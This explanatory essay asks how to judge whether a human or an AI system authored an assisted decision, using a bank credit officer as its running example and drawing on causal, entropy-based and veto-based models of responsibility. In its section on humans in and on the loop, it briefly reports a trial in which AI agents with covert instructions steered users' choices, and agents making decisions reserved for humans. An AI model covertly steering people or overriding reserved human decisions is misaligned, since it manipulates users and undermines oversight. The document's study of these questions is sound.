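# Tests of whether a human or an AI system authored a jointly made decision

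## What it means to ask who made an assisted decision

An assisted decision is one in which an AI system supplies options, a ranking, a recommendation or reasons, and a person has some part in the result. Examples include a radiologist reading a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas, and a judge consulting a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending before ruling on parole. Usually a person signs at the end, and for most practical purposes the signature settles whose decision it is. But a signature doesn't show whether the signer worked out the decision herself or barely looked at it. Authorship is the relation that makes a decision a person's own, rather than one she merely passes along. People who agree on every fact about how a decision was made can still disagree about whether a person authored it.

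Lending is a convenient case because the decisions are numerous, similar and easy to count. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives it as an ordinary example of a person and software deciding together, in which a bank employee relies on an AI system's credit assessment to decide whether a customer can borrow.

Suppose a credit officer handles 1,000 applications, and the system recommends refusing 300 and approving 700. She departs from its recommendation in 20 cases, approving 15 applicants it recommended refusing and refusing 5 it recommended approving. The bank ends up with 290 refusals and 710 approvals. Her departures make up 2% of all cases, but she departed from 5% of the recommended refusals and only about 0.7% of the recommended approvals.

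The bank's records of outcomes would be the same whether the officer read every file closely and concluded 980 times that the system was right, or clicked through them and stopped only where something looked odd.

### Four questions that sound like one

Someone who asks "Who made this decision?" may want to know who caused the outcome, who deserves blame or credit for it, who legally counts as the decision-maker, or whose judgement the decision expresses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" that separate most of these questions, and writers on automation have drawn on his work since. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt his scheme to AI systems and distinguish causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility.

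Causal responsibility, on their account, requires only that an actor be *a* cause of the outcome. They suggest a standard condition for this, that the actor's contribution must be a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the system recommended refusing an applicant and the officer did so. If the bank sends nothing out without a signature, her signature belongs to such a set. So does the recommendation, if she signed because of it, and so does the work of whoever chose the cut-off score. All of them caused the refusal. Causation can also be treated as a matter of degree, as in the responsibility quantification model of the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, which tries to measure how much of the outcome traces to the human.

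Blame and credit require more than causation. Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. An outcome is *attributable* to someone if she caused it, could practically have chosen not to, and was not ignorant of consequences she could reasonably have foreseen. It is then fair to ask her for her reasons. She is *accountable* for the outcome, and so open to resentment or punishment, only if she also fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could expect of her. A careful and correct refusal is therefore attributable to the officer, but she is not to blame for it. Porter and colleagues hold that outcomes cannot be attributable to an AI system in this sense, and that the system cannot be accountable for them, because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

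The public may see it differently. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) surveyed people about bail decisions and found that they assigned similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to AI and human advisers. This finding describes how people assign blame but doesn't show whether they are right to do so. The survey also left out cases in which the system and its human supervisor disagree, and the credit officer has 20 of those.

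The law often settles who is responsible for a decision before anyone starts work on it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lists roles in which law or professional rules require a human to own the decision and bear its consequences even if AI did the analysis, such as a physician signing a diagnosis, an engineer stamping structural plans, or a judge issuing a ruling. These rules assign responsibility by position, regardless of the person's own thinking. The law may therefore hold a person fully responsible for a bad outcome to which she contributed very little, a mismatch that Douer and Meyer (2018) describe in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

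The last question is whose judgement the decision expresses. Someone or something weighed this applicant's income against her debts and reached a conclusion. The officer may have done this herself, or she may have adopted a conclusion she had no part in reaching. Authorship is most closely tied to this question, though each of the other three is also relevant to it.

### The stages of a decision

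It is hard to say who made an assisted decision partly because "the decision" covers several pieces of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a person and a machine do together into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Within a single system, designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

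At the bank, gathering means collecting the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. Analysis uses these to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Selection is the choice between lending and refusing, and carrying out means sending the letter or transferring the money. A typical lending system would gather and analyse the information alone, propose a decision, and send the letter once the officer has confirmed it. The officer takes part only in selection, and shares that stage with the system.

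Parasuraman and colleagues set out ten levels of automation for that stage of choosing, and Gawron (2019) reproduces them in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5, where the credit officer works, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out automatically. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

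Automating an early stage of a decision can change what happens at a later one. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that in most recommendation-based systems, the person starts from the system's output, has to work backwards to make sense of it, and risks becoming a passive supervisor of an analysis she did not do. Their argument is conceptual and draws on earlier experiments. They also note that a low level of automation does not guarantee an attentive human.

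The stage at which a human enters a decision matters as much as what she does there. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI first ranks the candidates. The hiring manager makes a real choice, but only among the candidates above the ranking's threshold, and no human ever looks at the rest. The credit officer is better placed in this respect because she receives all 1,000 files. If the bank had sent her only the 700 that the system favoured, she could not have made the 15 loans to people the system would have refused.

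The choosing stage can itself be divided into proposing an option and selecting one. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who carried out AI-assisted work which side had done each. For decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern was for the AI to propose and the human to select (55.4%). Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and the AI in 9.2%. These figures are self-reported, and people may well remember choosing what they only accepted. Still, they make it hard to assign a whole decision to one side. In the credit officer's 980 agreements, the AI also proposed and she selected, but she had only one proposal each time.

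### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe the human's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by causal structure. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. The dividing line falls between level 5 of the ten-level scale, which requires her approval, and level 6, which gives her a chance to veto.

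The credit officer is in the loop for all 1,000 applications because no letter goes out until she signs. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. If the bank instead let every recommendation take effect at five o'clock unless she stopped it, she would be on the loop. She might read the same files and stop the same 20, but she would be causally necessary only for the 20 outcomes she changed. The other 980 would follow the default. Baum and Laux add that her watching would still matter in those cases, if she was in fact watching, because she would have caught a bad recommendation.

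Neither phrase describes how well the human does the job. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* repeats a warning that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and adds that some may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers disclose which decisions they reserve for humans and any case in which an AI agent made one of them anyway. It cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their agent had covert instructions to favour. All of these people formally made the choice themselves, but how much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have picked the same option without it.

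### The four tests

Four tests of human authorship have some claim to be the right one. Each comes with a question for the officer.

- The difference test: would the outcome have been different if someone had taken out the human's contribution and left the system to run? For the officer: which applicants would have received another answer if the bank had simply sent out the recommendations?
- The veto test: could the human have refused or changed the outcome, whether or not she did? For the officer: could you have decided the other way on this file, including on the 980 where you went along?
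- The understanding test: can the human give the reasons on which the decision rests and answer for them? For the officer: why did this applicant get a refusal, and do you stand behind that reason?
- The unaided-ability test: could the human have produced suitable options or a sound decision without the system? For the officer: if the system had been down that day, could you have decided this file properly yourself?

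Three of these tests roughly match conditions that Porter and colleagues set for attributability, which they describe as a matter of authorship. Their causal condition resembles the difference test but is weaker, since a person can be one cause of an outcome that would have happened anyway. Their control condition is close to the veto test. Their knowledge condition matches the understanding test more loosely, because it is about foreseeing consequences and the understanding test is about having reasons.

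The unaided-ability test has no counterpart on their list. The closest thing is Baum and Laux's distinction between two ways of thinking with a machine. In the *complementary* case, the human could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. In the *hybrid* case, she could not, because the system's representations are part of what she perceives or how she reasons. Their example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay.

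A test can also give different answers for a single refusal and for the officer's handling of the whole batch of 1,000. By the difference test, she altered 20 outcomes in the batch but not that of the applicant whose refusal she confirmed.

### Who needs an answer

An applicant who has just been refused credit has the most immediate interest in knowing who made the decision. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, an applicant whose credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data can obtain human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and the logic of its automated part, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). How much the review helps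 her depends on whether the reviewer judges her file afresh or just repeats the recommendation.

The officer risks being blamed for a judgement that was never hers. Porter and colleagues call a human operator a "liability sink" if she absorbs the legal liability for a system's failure, often because she is the easiest person to sue, and a "moral crumple zone" if she absorbs the blame. They point to the safety driver of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite the company's well-documented engineering failures. The credit officer has 1,000 signatures on file. If one of her 15 extra loans goes bad, everyone can see that it was her idea, which gives her a reason to make fewer of them.

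Regardless of the officer's role, the directive requires the bank to assess creditworthiness thoroughly, document its procedures and provide the human intervention. Beyond those duties, authorship affects how a claimant can hold the bank liable. An employer can be vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work. An AI system is not a legal person anywhere, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the bank would be vicariously liable. If the officer did nothing wrong, a claimant would probably have to show fault in the bank's own conduct, for instance in how it chose or checked the system, or else make a claim against the firm that built it.

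A court has to know whose conduct to examine. In a negligence claim, it must find that somebody owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a harm that falls within the scope of that duty. Whether an officer breached her duty by signing a decision depends partly on what she could have known and done at the time. Some statutes also attach different rights to a decision that software made alone than to one in which a person had a real part, so a court applying them must determine who made the decision.

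## The view that the human must have made a difference to the outcome

A direct way to test whether someone made a decision is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without her. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses an example from Horowitz and Scharre's writing on weapons, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button every time a light goes on. Each press authorises a weapon to fire, so a human approves every shot. But if an engineer wired the light directly to the trigger, the weapon would fire the same shots at the same targets, so the operator does not determine where they go.

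The difference test generalises from this operator's case. It holds that a person did not make a decision if removing them would not have changed the outcome. Its main attraction is that an organisation can't pass it with paperwork. A bank that wants to claim humans make its lending decisions can hire an officer, give her a title and collect 1,000 signatures at little cost, but it is much harder to make the outcomes depend on her. The test also fits cases where nobody doubts who decided. For example, the 15 applicants whom the credit officer approved against the system's recommendation have their loans because she was there.

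### What to take away, and what to put in its place

"Would it have turned out differently without her?" can mean two things. Suppose the system recommended refusing an applicant a loan and the officer refused it. The question can mean whether he would have got the loan if she had judged his file differently. He would have, and the outcome would likewise have changed for any of the 1,000 files. The answer is yes wherever she had the power to reject the recommendation, so this is really the veto test. The question can also mean whether he would have got the loan if the bank had no officer and sent out the recommendations as they stood. He would still have been refused. This second question is the difference test proper.

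A structural causal model helps to distinguish the two. It lists the variables in a situation and gives each an equation showing how it depends on the others. To evaluate a counterfactual, one replaces an equation and recomputes the variables that depend on it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies such models to responsibility shared between people and AI systems. The bank example needs four variables: the applicant's file, the recommendation Y (which depends on the file), the officer's choice X (which depends on the file and on Y), and the letter Z (which copies X). Varying the officer's judgement means setting X to its opposite, while removing her means deleting X and letting Z copy Y.

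One can also ask whether the outcome would have been different without the AI, by deleting Y and working out what X would have been from the file alone. The human, the AI, both or neither may have made a difference.

| What happened | Without the officer | Without the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends refusal. She approves, as she would have done on her own. | Different | Same |
| The system recommends refusal. She would have approved on her own, but she follows it. | Same | Different |
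| The system recommends approval but notes that the employer's address is a private flat. She would have missed this. She looks into it and refuses. | Different | Different |
| The system recommends refusal. She would have refused anyway. | Same | Same |

In the third row, the officer and the system would each have approved the loan alone, and only their combination led to a refusal. In the fourth row, neither made a difference, although somebody clearly refused the applicant. So a large part for the human does not mean a small part for the system, or vice versa. The bank's records also do not show whether a confirmed refusal belongs in the second row or the fourth.

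The result of the difference test also depends on what replaces the person it removes. The definition used here leaves the system to run without the officer, which makes sense if the question is whether she or the system decided. If the bank instead left her post empty, no letters would go out, so she would have made a difference to all 1,000 applicants, including any she signed for without looking. If a colleague with the same training took over her files, perhaps only a handful of outcomes would change, so she would have made almost no difference even though human judgement had still affected some outcomes.

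The officer's presence can affect how the system is set up, which complicates the question of what would have happened if the system had been left to run without her. Designers who expect an officer to review every refusal can set a strict cut-off score, whereas a bank with no officer would probably have set a looser one. A test that removes her but keeps the strict cut-off gives her credit for correcting refusals that the system recommended only because she was there to correct them.

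### Degrees of difference for a single decision

The plain test gives only a yes or a no, while the counterfactual pivotality model, which Douer and Meyer discuss before proposing their own, gives a degree of responsibility. An agent's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other agents' actions, that would make the agent's own action decisive. If a committee of eleven votes 6 to 5, each member of the majority is already decisive, so N is 0 and each one's responsibility is 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each member's responsibility is 1/6.

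At the officer's bank, N is 0 on every file because her signature always decides the outcome. Pivotality therefore gives her a score of 1 on every file, the same answer as the veto test. Another bank might refuse an applicant whenever either the officer or the system recommends refusal. If both do, the officer's refusal isn't decisive, but it would become decisive if the system's recommendation changed. N is then 1, and the officer and the system each score 1/2.

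Douer and Meyer object that the pivotality model is deterministic and evaluates one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs an average over future decisions. They add that most humans and machines depend on each other's work, and are neither full substitutes nor full complements.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) covers outcomes that depend partly on chance. Porter and colleagues require a cause to be a necessary element of a sufficient set, and Mu and Najib apply this condition to groups of agents whose joint behaviour guarantees the outcome. They measure each agent's degree of responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. An agent's share is the average amount by which it raises the probability of the outcome when it joins the group, taken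 over every order in which the agents could join.

Their example is two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, neither of which brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If neither car brakes, a crash is certain. The probability of a crash is 0.6 if only the second car brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's share is then ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 risk would have remained even if both cars had braked.

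Mu and Najib also face the stand-in problem, because they have to decide what the agents outside the group do. They assume that those agents do everything they can to prevent the outcome. In the bank's case, this means replacing the removed officer with one who is determined to approve the loan, rather than letting the system run on its own.

An officer's share of a refusal then depends on how she would have reacted to a different recommendation. If she would have refused this applicant whatever the system recommended, her conduct alone guarantees the refusal, so her share is 1 and the system's is 0. If another officer signs whatever appears on the screen, neither she nor the system guarantees the refusal alone, but together they do, so each gets 1/2. This improves on the plain test, under which neither officer made a difference. But both officers signed identical letters, so nobody could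 work out either share from the letter.

Qi and colleagues object that methods based on Shapley values and on actual causality (the analysis of what caused one particular event) tend to blame the larger contributor too heavily. This is a reason not to use the shares to assign blame. It is a weaker objection to using them to test authorship, because the larger contributor to a decision may have done nothing blameworthy, as when the decision is a correct refusal.

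### Douer and Meyer's share

Douer and Meyer's responsibility quantification model drops the single case and asks how much of the variation in a long run of outcomes the system's output leaves unexplained. They call the result the human's causal responsibility, and it is the quantity meant here by causal share. In its simplest form, the share is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where Y is the system's recommendation and X is the human's choice. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the officer will do with a file before one knows anything about it, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the recommendation.

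The officer refuses 29% of applicants and approves 71%. H(X) is therefore −(0.29 log₂ 0.29 + 0.71 log₂ 0.71), or about 0.869 bits.

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after each kind of recommendation, weighted by how often that kind occurs. She departs from 5% of the 300 recommended refusals, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about each. She departs from about 0.7% of the 700 recommended approvals, which leaves 0.061 bits. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.286 + 0.7 × 0.061, or about 0.129 bits.

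The share is 0.129 / 0.869, or about 0.15. Knowing the recommendation removes 85% of the uncertainty about her choice, and the other 15% is attributed to her. Her share is much larger than her 2% rate of departure because entropy gives rare events more weight than their frequency. If she had departed twice as often, in 30 of the recommended refusals and 10 of the recommended approvals, the share would have been about 0.25.

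The full version of the formula is more demanding because it conditions on everything the automation received and computed, as well as on its recommendation. Suppose the officer sees only the income, debts and repayment history that the system gathered, and applies a consistent rule of her own to them. These figures then determine her choice, so the full formula gives her a share of 0, even if her rule is nothing like the system's. Douer and Meyer would probably accept this, since on their account humans have a significant share only when they add something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement about what to do.

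Drafting needs a different formula because a letter can be written in countless ways, not just two. One measure starts with the finished text's self-information, which is how improbable the text is, in bits, for a language model that has seen none of the person's input. It then divides the mutual information between the input and the text, which is the number of bits by which the input reduces that improbability, by the self-information. If a refusal letter has 400 bits of self-information for a model without the officer's notes and 300 once the model has them, the officer's contribution is 100/400, or 0.25.

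The text measure scores a person's contribution by how much her input explains, whereas Douer and Meyer's measure scores it by how much the machine's output leaves unexplained. The text measure can also easily give misleading scores. Someone who pastes in a colleague's letter and asks the model to fix the commas will score close to 1. An officer who types "refuse, the payslip is forged" has decided everything that matters to the applicant, but her input may account for only a small part of the information in the letter.

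### What the model predicts and what people do

Douer and Meyer first applied their model to a weapon that detects and classifies targets and needs some human involvement before it fires. The human and the machine each observe a different feature of the target, and each has a detection sensitivity. This measures how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, as the distance between the average signals from the two kinds in standard deviations. They assume that the human is rational and knows how good the machine is.

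On this measure, the human's share of a decision increases with her own sensitivity and decreases with the machine's, so a company could increase its staff's share by buying less accurate software. The share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and close to 0 when it is more than three times hers. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little useful information.

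The human's share also depends on how differently she and the machine weigh the possible errors. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% if both weigh the errors alike. It rises to 40–50% if their thresholds for acting differ more than tenfold, because a rational person relies less on advice based on different priorities, however accurate it is. For example, a bank's system might be set to avoid bad loans even if that means rejecting many good customers, while the loan officer also wants to avoid turning good customers away. The model would give her a larger share than a colleague who agreed with the system's priorities.

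Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Students saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject the item it represented. Rectangles for defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those for good items. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had labeled the item defective. Douer and Meyer set the students' sensitivity by changing the overlap, and the system's by changing the accuracy of the light. In the first study, 60 students each worked with a weak system and a strong one.

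| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions are roughly right except in the second row, where weak judges working with a strong system kept almost four times the share they should have. Their effective sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Much of their extra share consisted of mistakes that the system alone would not have made.

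A second study paired 30 weak judges with two strong systems, one that matched their priorities and one so biased toward catching defects that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the good ones. The model predicted shares of 12% and 73%, and Douer and Meyer measured 43% and 85%. Over the six conditions of the two studies, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore ranked the conditions correctly, but its predictions were off by more than 30 points when weak judges worked with a strong system that matched their priorities. The students' ratings of their own contribution also closely followed their measured shares.

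People who only watch someone use an automated system judge that person's responsibility less accurately than the user does. In Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), 30 students did the same task while 30 others sat behind them and observed. The students doing the task had measured shares of 81% with a weak system and 49% with a strong one, against predictions of 69% and 12%. They rated their own responsibility at 4.5 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers therefore saw less difference between the two systems than the users did.

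Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a much wider gap at an Israeli dairy. An alert signals to the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and needs flushing with detergent. The alert is wrong about once in 4,000 times. Climbing up to check an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs about 5,040. Even if the operator suspects that milk is left, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8%. Checking would then cost about 748 shekels on average and obeying about 11. The best operator therefore always obeys, and his share of the responsibility is 0.

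They then described to five people at the dairy a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. The sample is small, but the reasons are interesting. The supervisor and the two managers applied something close to the veto test when they pointed out that the operator could have consulted the shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour earlier.

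Larger samples also suggest that ordinary judgement only partly follows the difference test. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7 as AI involvement rose, so they still held the human partly responsible when it was high. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants preferred to assign causality and blame to the human over the AI even when both had made the same decision. A defender of the difference test can reply that people are wrong about this, as the dairy's managers arguably were.

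The way an employer describes the job also affects the human's share. In Douer and Meyer's model, being in the loop and being on the loop can give the same share, because the same flow of information represents both. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to account for how the automation's role is presented, and ran an experiment with 400 participants. People tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. So the bank could probably reduce its officer's share without changing the software, by telling her that the system decides and she supervises it.

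The original model also assumes that people's habits stay constant. If an officer reads files closely in the morning and clicks through them after lunch, the model gives a single average that describes neither half of her day. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, by Saad and Meyer, extends the model to decisions in which conditions change over time.

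### Tossing a coin and agreeing independently

If the officer ignores the screen and the files and tosses a coin for each applicant, her choices are independent of the recommendations, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and her share is 1, the highest possible. The plain difference test has the same fault. If the bank removed her and let the system run, about 500 of the 1,000 applicants would get a different answer, so she passes by a much wider margin than the officer who reads the files, even though nobody's judgement decided those loans.

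Douer and Meyer can answer this objection because they claim only that meaningful human control *requires* some causal responsibility. On this reading, a person must have some causal responsibility to have made the decisions, but even a large share doesn't guarantee that they did. The coin example then refutes only the claim that making a difference is enough to have made the decisions.

An officer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends changes all 1,000 outcomes, but her share is 0 because we can predict her choice exactly from the recommendation. For an officer who approves everyone, H(X) is 0 and the share is undefined. The formula measures how well the recommendation predicts an officer's choice, which is usually related to whether she makes a difference but is not the same thing.

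The most damaging case for the view is an officer who reads each file and makes up her mind before she looks at the recommendation, then finds that she and the system agree in 98% of cases. If her 20 disagreements fall where the first officer's departures fell, the two officers have the same joint pattern of recommendations and choices, and so the same share of 0.15. Yet the careful officer made 1,000 decisions, while the first may have made only 20 and accepted the rest of the recommendations without deciding for herself. This objection does count against the claim that making a difference is *necessary*, since by any ordinary standard the careful officer decided the 980 files on which she agreed with the system.

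Entropy is calculated from what happened, so it can show that two things go together without showing that one caused the other. Suppose the bank trained its system on this officer's past decisions. The better the system learned her judgement, the better its recommendations would predict her choices, and the closer her share would come to 0, even though the loans would increasingly reflect her judgement.

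We can distinguish the two officers with the structural model but not with the entropies. If the file stays fixed and the recommendation switches from refusal to approval, the careful officer still refuses and the other one approves. Finding this out requires an intervention, such as deliberately showing officers some wrong recommendations. A better formula applied to the same records isn't enough. The question in the difference test proper is what would happen to the outcome without the officer, whereas the question here is what she would choose if the system had recommended something else. The second question seems closer to authorship, and a defender of the difference test might do well to adopt it.

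### When either would have been enough

The careful officer's 980 agreements are cases of overdetermination, in which either of two sources would have produced the same outcome alone. For example, an applicant has defaulted on three loans in two years. The system recommends refusing him, and the officer has already decided to refuse him. He would still be refused without the system's recommendation or without the officer's decision. If making a difference is necessary for deciding, then neither the officer nor the system decided anything.

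Accepting this and saying that the defaults settled the matter sounds reasonable for this applicant, but it generalises badly. As the officer and the system get better at judging credit, they will agree more often, and fewer refusals will have an author. If both judged perfectly, they would always agree, and no refusal would have an author.

Another way to defend the view is to describe the outcome more finely, as this particular letter, signed at ten past three. The officer then made a difference, because without her there would have been a different letter. But by that standard anyone who signs makes a difference, including an officer who signs without reading.

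The formal measures offer a better reply. Pivotality measures how much else would have to change before the officer's refusal mattered, and gives her 1/2 at the bank where either party can refuse. Mu and Najib's method gives her the whole share at her own bank, provided she would have refused whatever the system recommended. Both results are sensible, but the measures no longer test what would happen if the bank took her out and let the system run. They consider what would have happened if the system had behaved differently too, so the officer gets credit for refusing in a situation that never arose.

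One could instead look at which process produced the signature. The careful officer refused because of her own reading of the file, and the system's recommendation came too late to play any part. I think most people would say this about the case, but it settles authorship by tracing where the judgement came from, and no longer by asking whether the human made a difference to the outcome.

As a last resort, the defender can judge the officer's whole practice rather than each refusal separately. Her agreement on the 980 files then counts because she would have departed from the recommendation if it had been bad. Baum and Laux said something similar about the person on the loop, whose monitoring matters even when she lets the default stand. But when the recommendation was good, this credits her with an intervention she never had to make. The refusal is now hers because she could have stopped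 it, whether or not anything would have changed without her. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether responsibility requires this kind of power, largely over thought experiments introduced by Harry Frankfurt.

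## The view that the power to refuse is enough

Under the veto test, a decision made with an AI system's help belongs to the person who could have refused or changed it, whether or not they did. Government ministers are already treated this way. A minister signs many papers that her officials drafted. She may change nothing in them, and on some subjects she would never have formed a view without the draft. Parliament and the press still treat the decisions as hers, because nothing took effect until she signed and she could have sent any of the papers back.

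This view resolves the cases that were hardest for the difference test. The careful credit officer who agreed with the system on 980 files could have decided each of them the other way, so all 1,000 decisions are hers. It doesn't matter that the applicant with three defaults would have been refused without her. She also doesn't lose authorship as the system improves and gives her fewer reasons to disagree.

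The test is also strict in a way that many people find right. A minister who signs a bad paper and then explains that she hadn't read it still made the decision, and she has admitted to making it badly. On this view, the officer who clicks through her files without looking is in the same position, and her bank can't excuse her by blaming the software.

A veto is also easy to check. An auditor can load a dummy file into the officer's software and see whether it accepts a reversed recommendation. This requires no record of past decisions, whereas measuring causal share requires a long run of them and gives no answer for a single file. That convenience may help explain why lawmakers like the arrangement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that over forty US government policies require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them. They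 criticize policymakers for often inserting a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together.

### Having a strategy that guarantees prevention

"Could have refused" is clear enough when one person signs but becomes vague when several people share a decision. Naumov and Tao (2025) give it an exact meaning in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They represent a decision procedure as a tree. At each branching point, the participants' combined actions determine which branch the procedure follows, and every path ends in an outcome, Yes or No. A participant is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path the procedure took, she had a strategy that guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.

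We can find these points by working backwards from the ends of the tree. For example, to find where the officer can force a Yes, we first count every end labelled Yes. We then count any earlier point where she has an action that can lead only to points already counted. Repeating this second step up to the root finds every point from which she can force a Yes.

To launch a Minuteman II nuclear missile, the president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. Under the definition, all three are responsible if the missile is launched, because any one of them could have stopped it. But suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the president does not authorise a launch. None of the three could have guaranteed a launch, since each depended on the other two, so nobody is responsible for the missile not being launched. Naumov and Tao call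 the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap.

The two officers act at the same time. Letting people decide in turn often helps close the gap, because whoever goes last knows what the others have done. But Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that it doesn't always help. In many US states, for example, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it, and the board decides first.

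| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Has no say | Executed | Nobody |
| Supports | Refuses | Executed | The governor |
| Supports | Grants | Spared | The board and the governor |

Suppose the board refuses, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused even with its support. The governor could not have saved him either, because the board's refusal was final. By this definition, neither is responsible for the innocent man's death. Jiang and Naumov mention a different notion, "seeing to it", on which the board is responsible because its action made the execution certain. A defender of the veto test could add this notion to her own, but it concerns what the board did rather than what it could have prevented.

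At the bank where either the officer or the system can refuse an applicant, the rules have the same structure as the clemency rules. When the system refuses, the officer can't secure the loan, and the system couldn't have secured it either, since she might have refused. The applicant therefore can't hold either of them responsible. At the officer's own bank, her signature decides whether each loan is approved or refused. Naumov and Tao call someone in this position a dictator, and they prove that a procedure has no gap exactly when every path through it contains a point at which somebody is a dictator. So an officer's power to refuse doesn't close the gap unless she also has the power to approve.

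In another of their examples, a dean can decide a matter herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none of them controls it alone. The dean is responsible for every possible result, including those the committee chooses, because she could have settled the matter herself. By the same reasoning, a bank manager is responsible for everything that software decides after she has chosen to rely on it.

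In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) address the remaining gaps by asking who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. In the clemency case this is the board. Had it supported the prisoner, the governor would have had to save him or be responsible for his death. Jiang and Naumov prove that when several participants each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible, either for the outcome or for a gap in responsibility at some level. At the bank where either party can refuse, the software moves first. In their paper on sequential decisions, they suggest that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should, for now, probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. The applicant could then complain to the bank, which chose to give its software a refusal that nobody could reverse.

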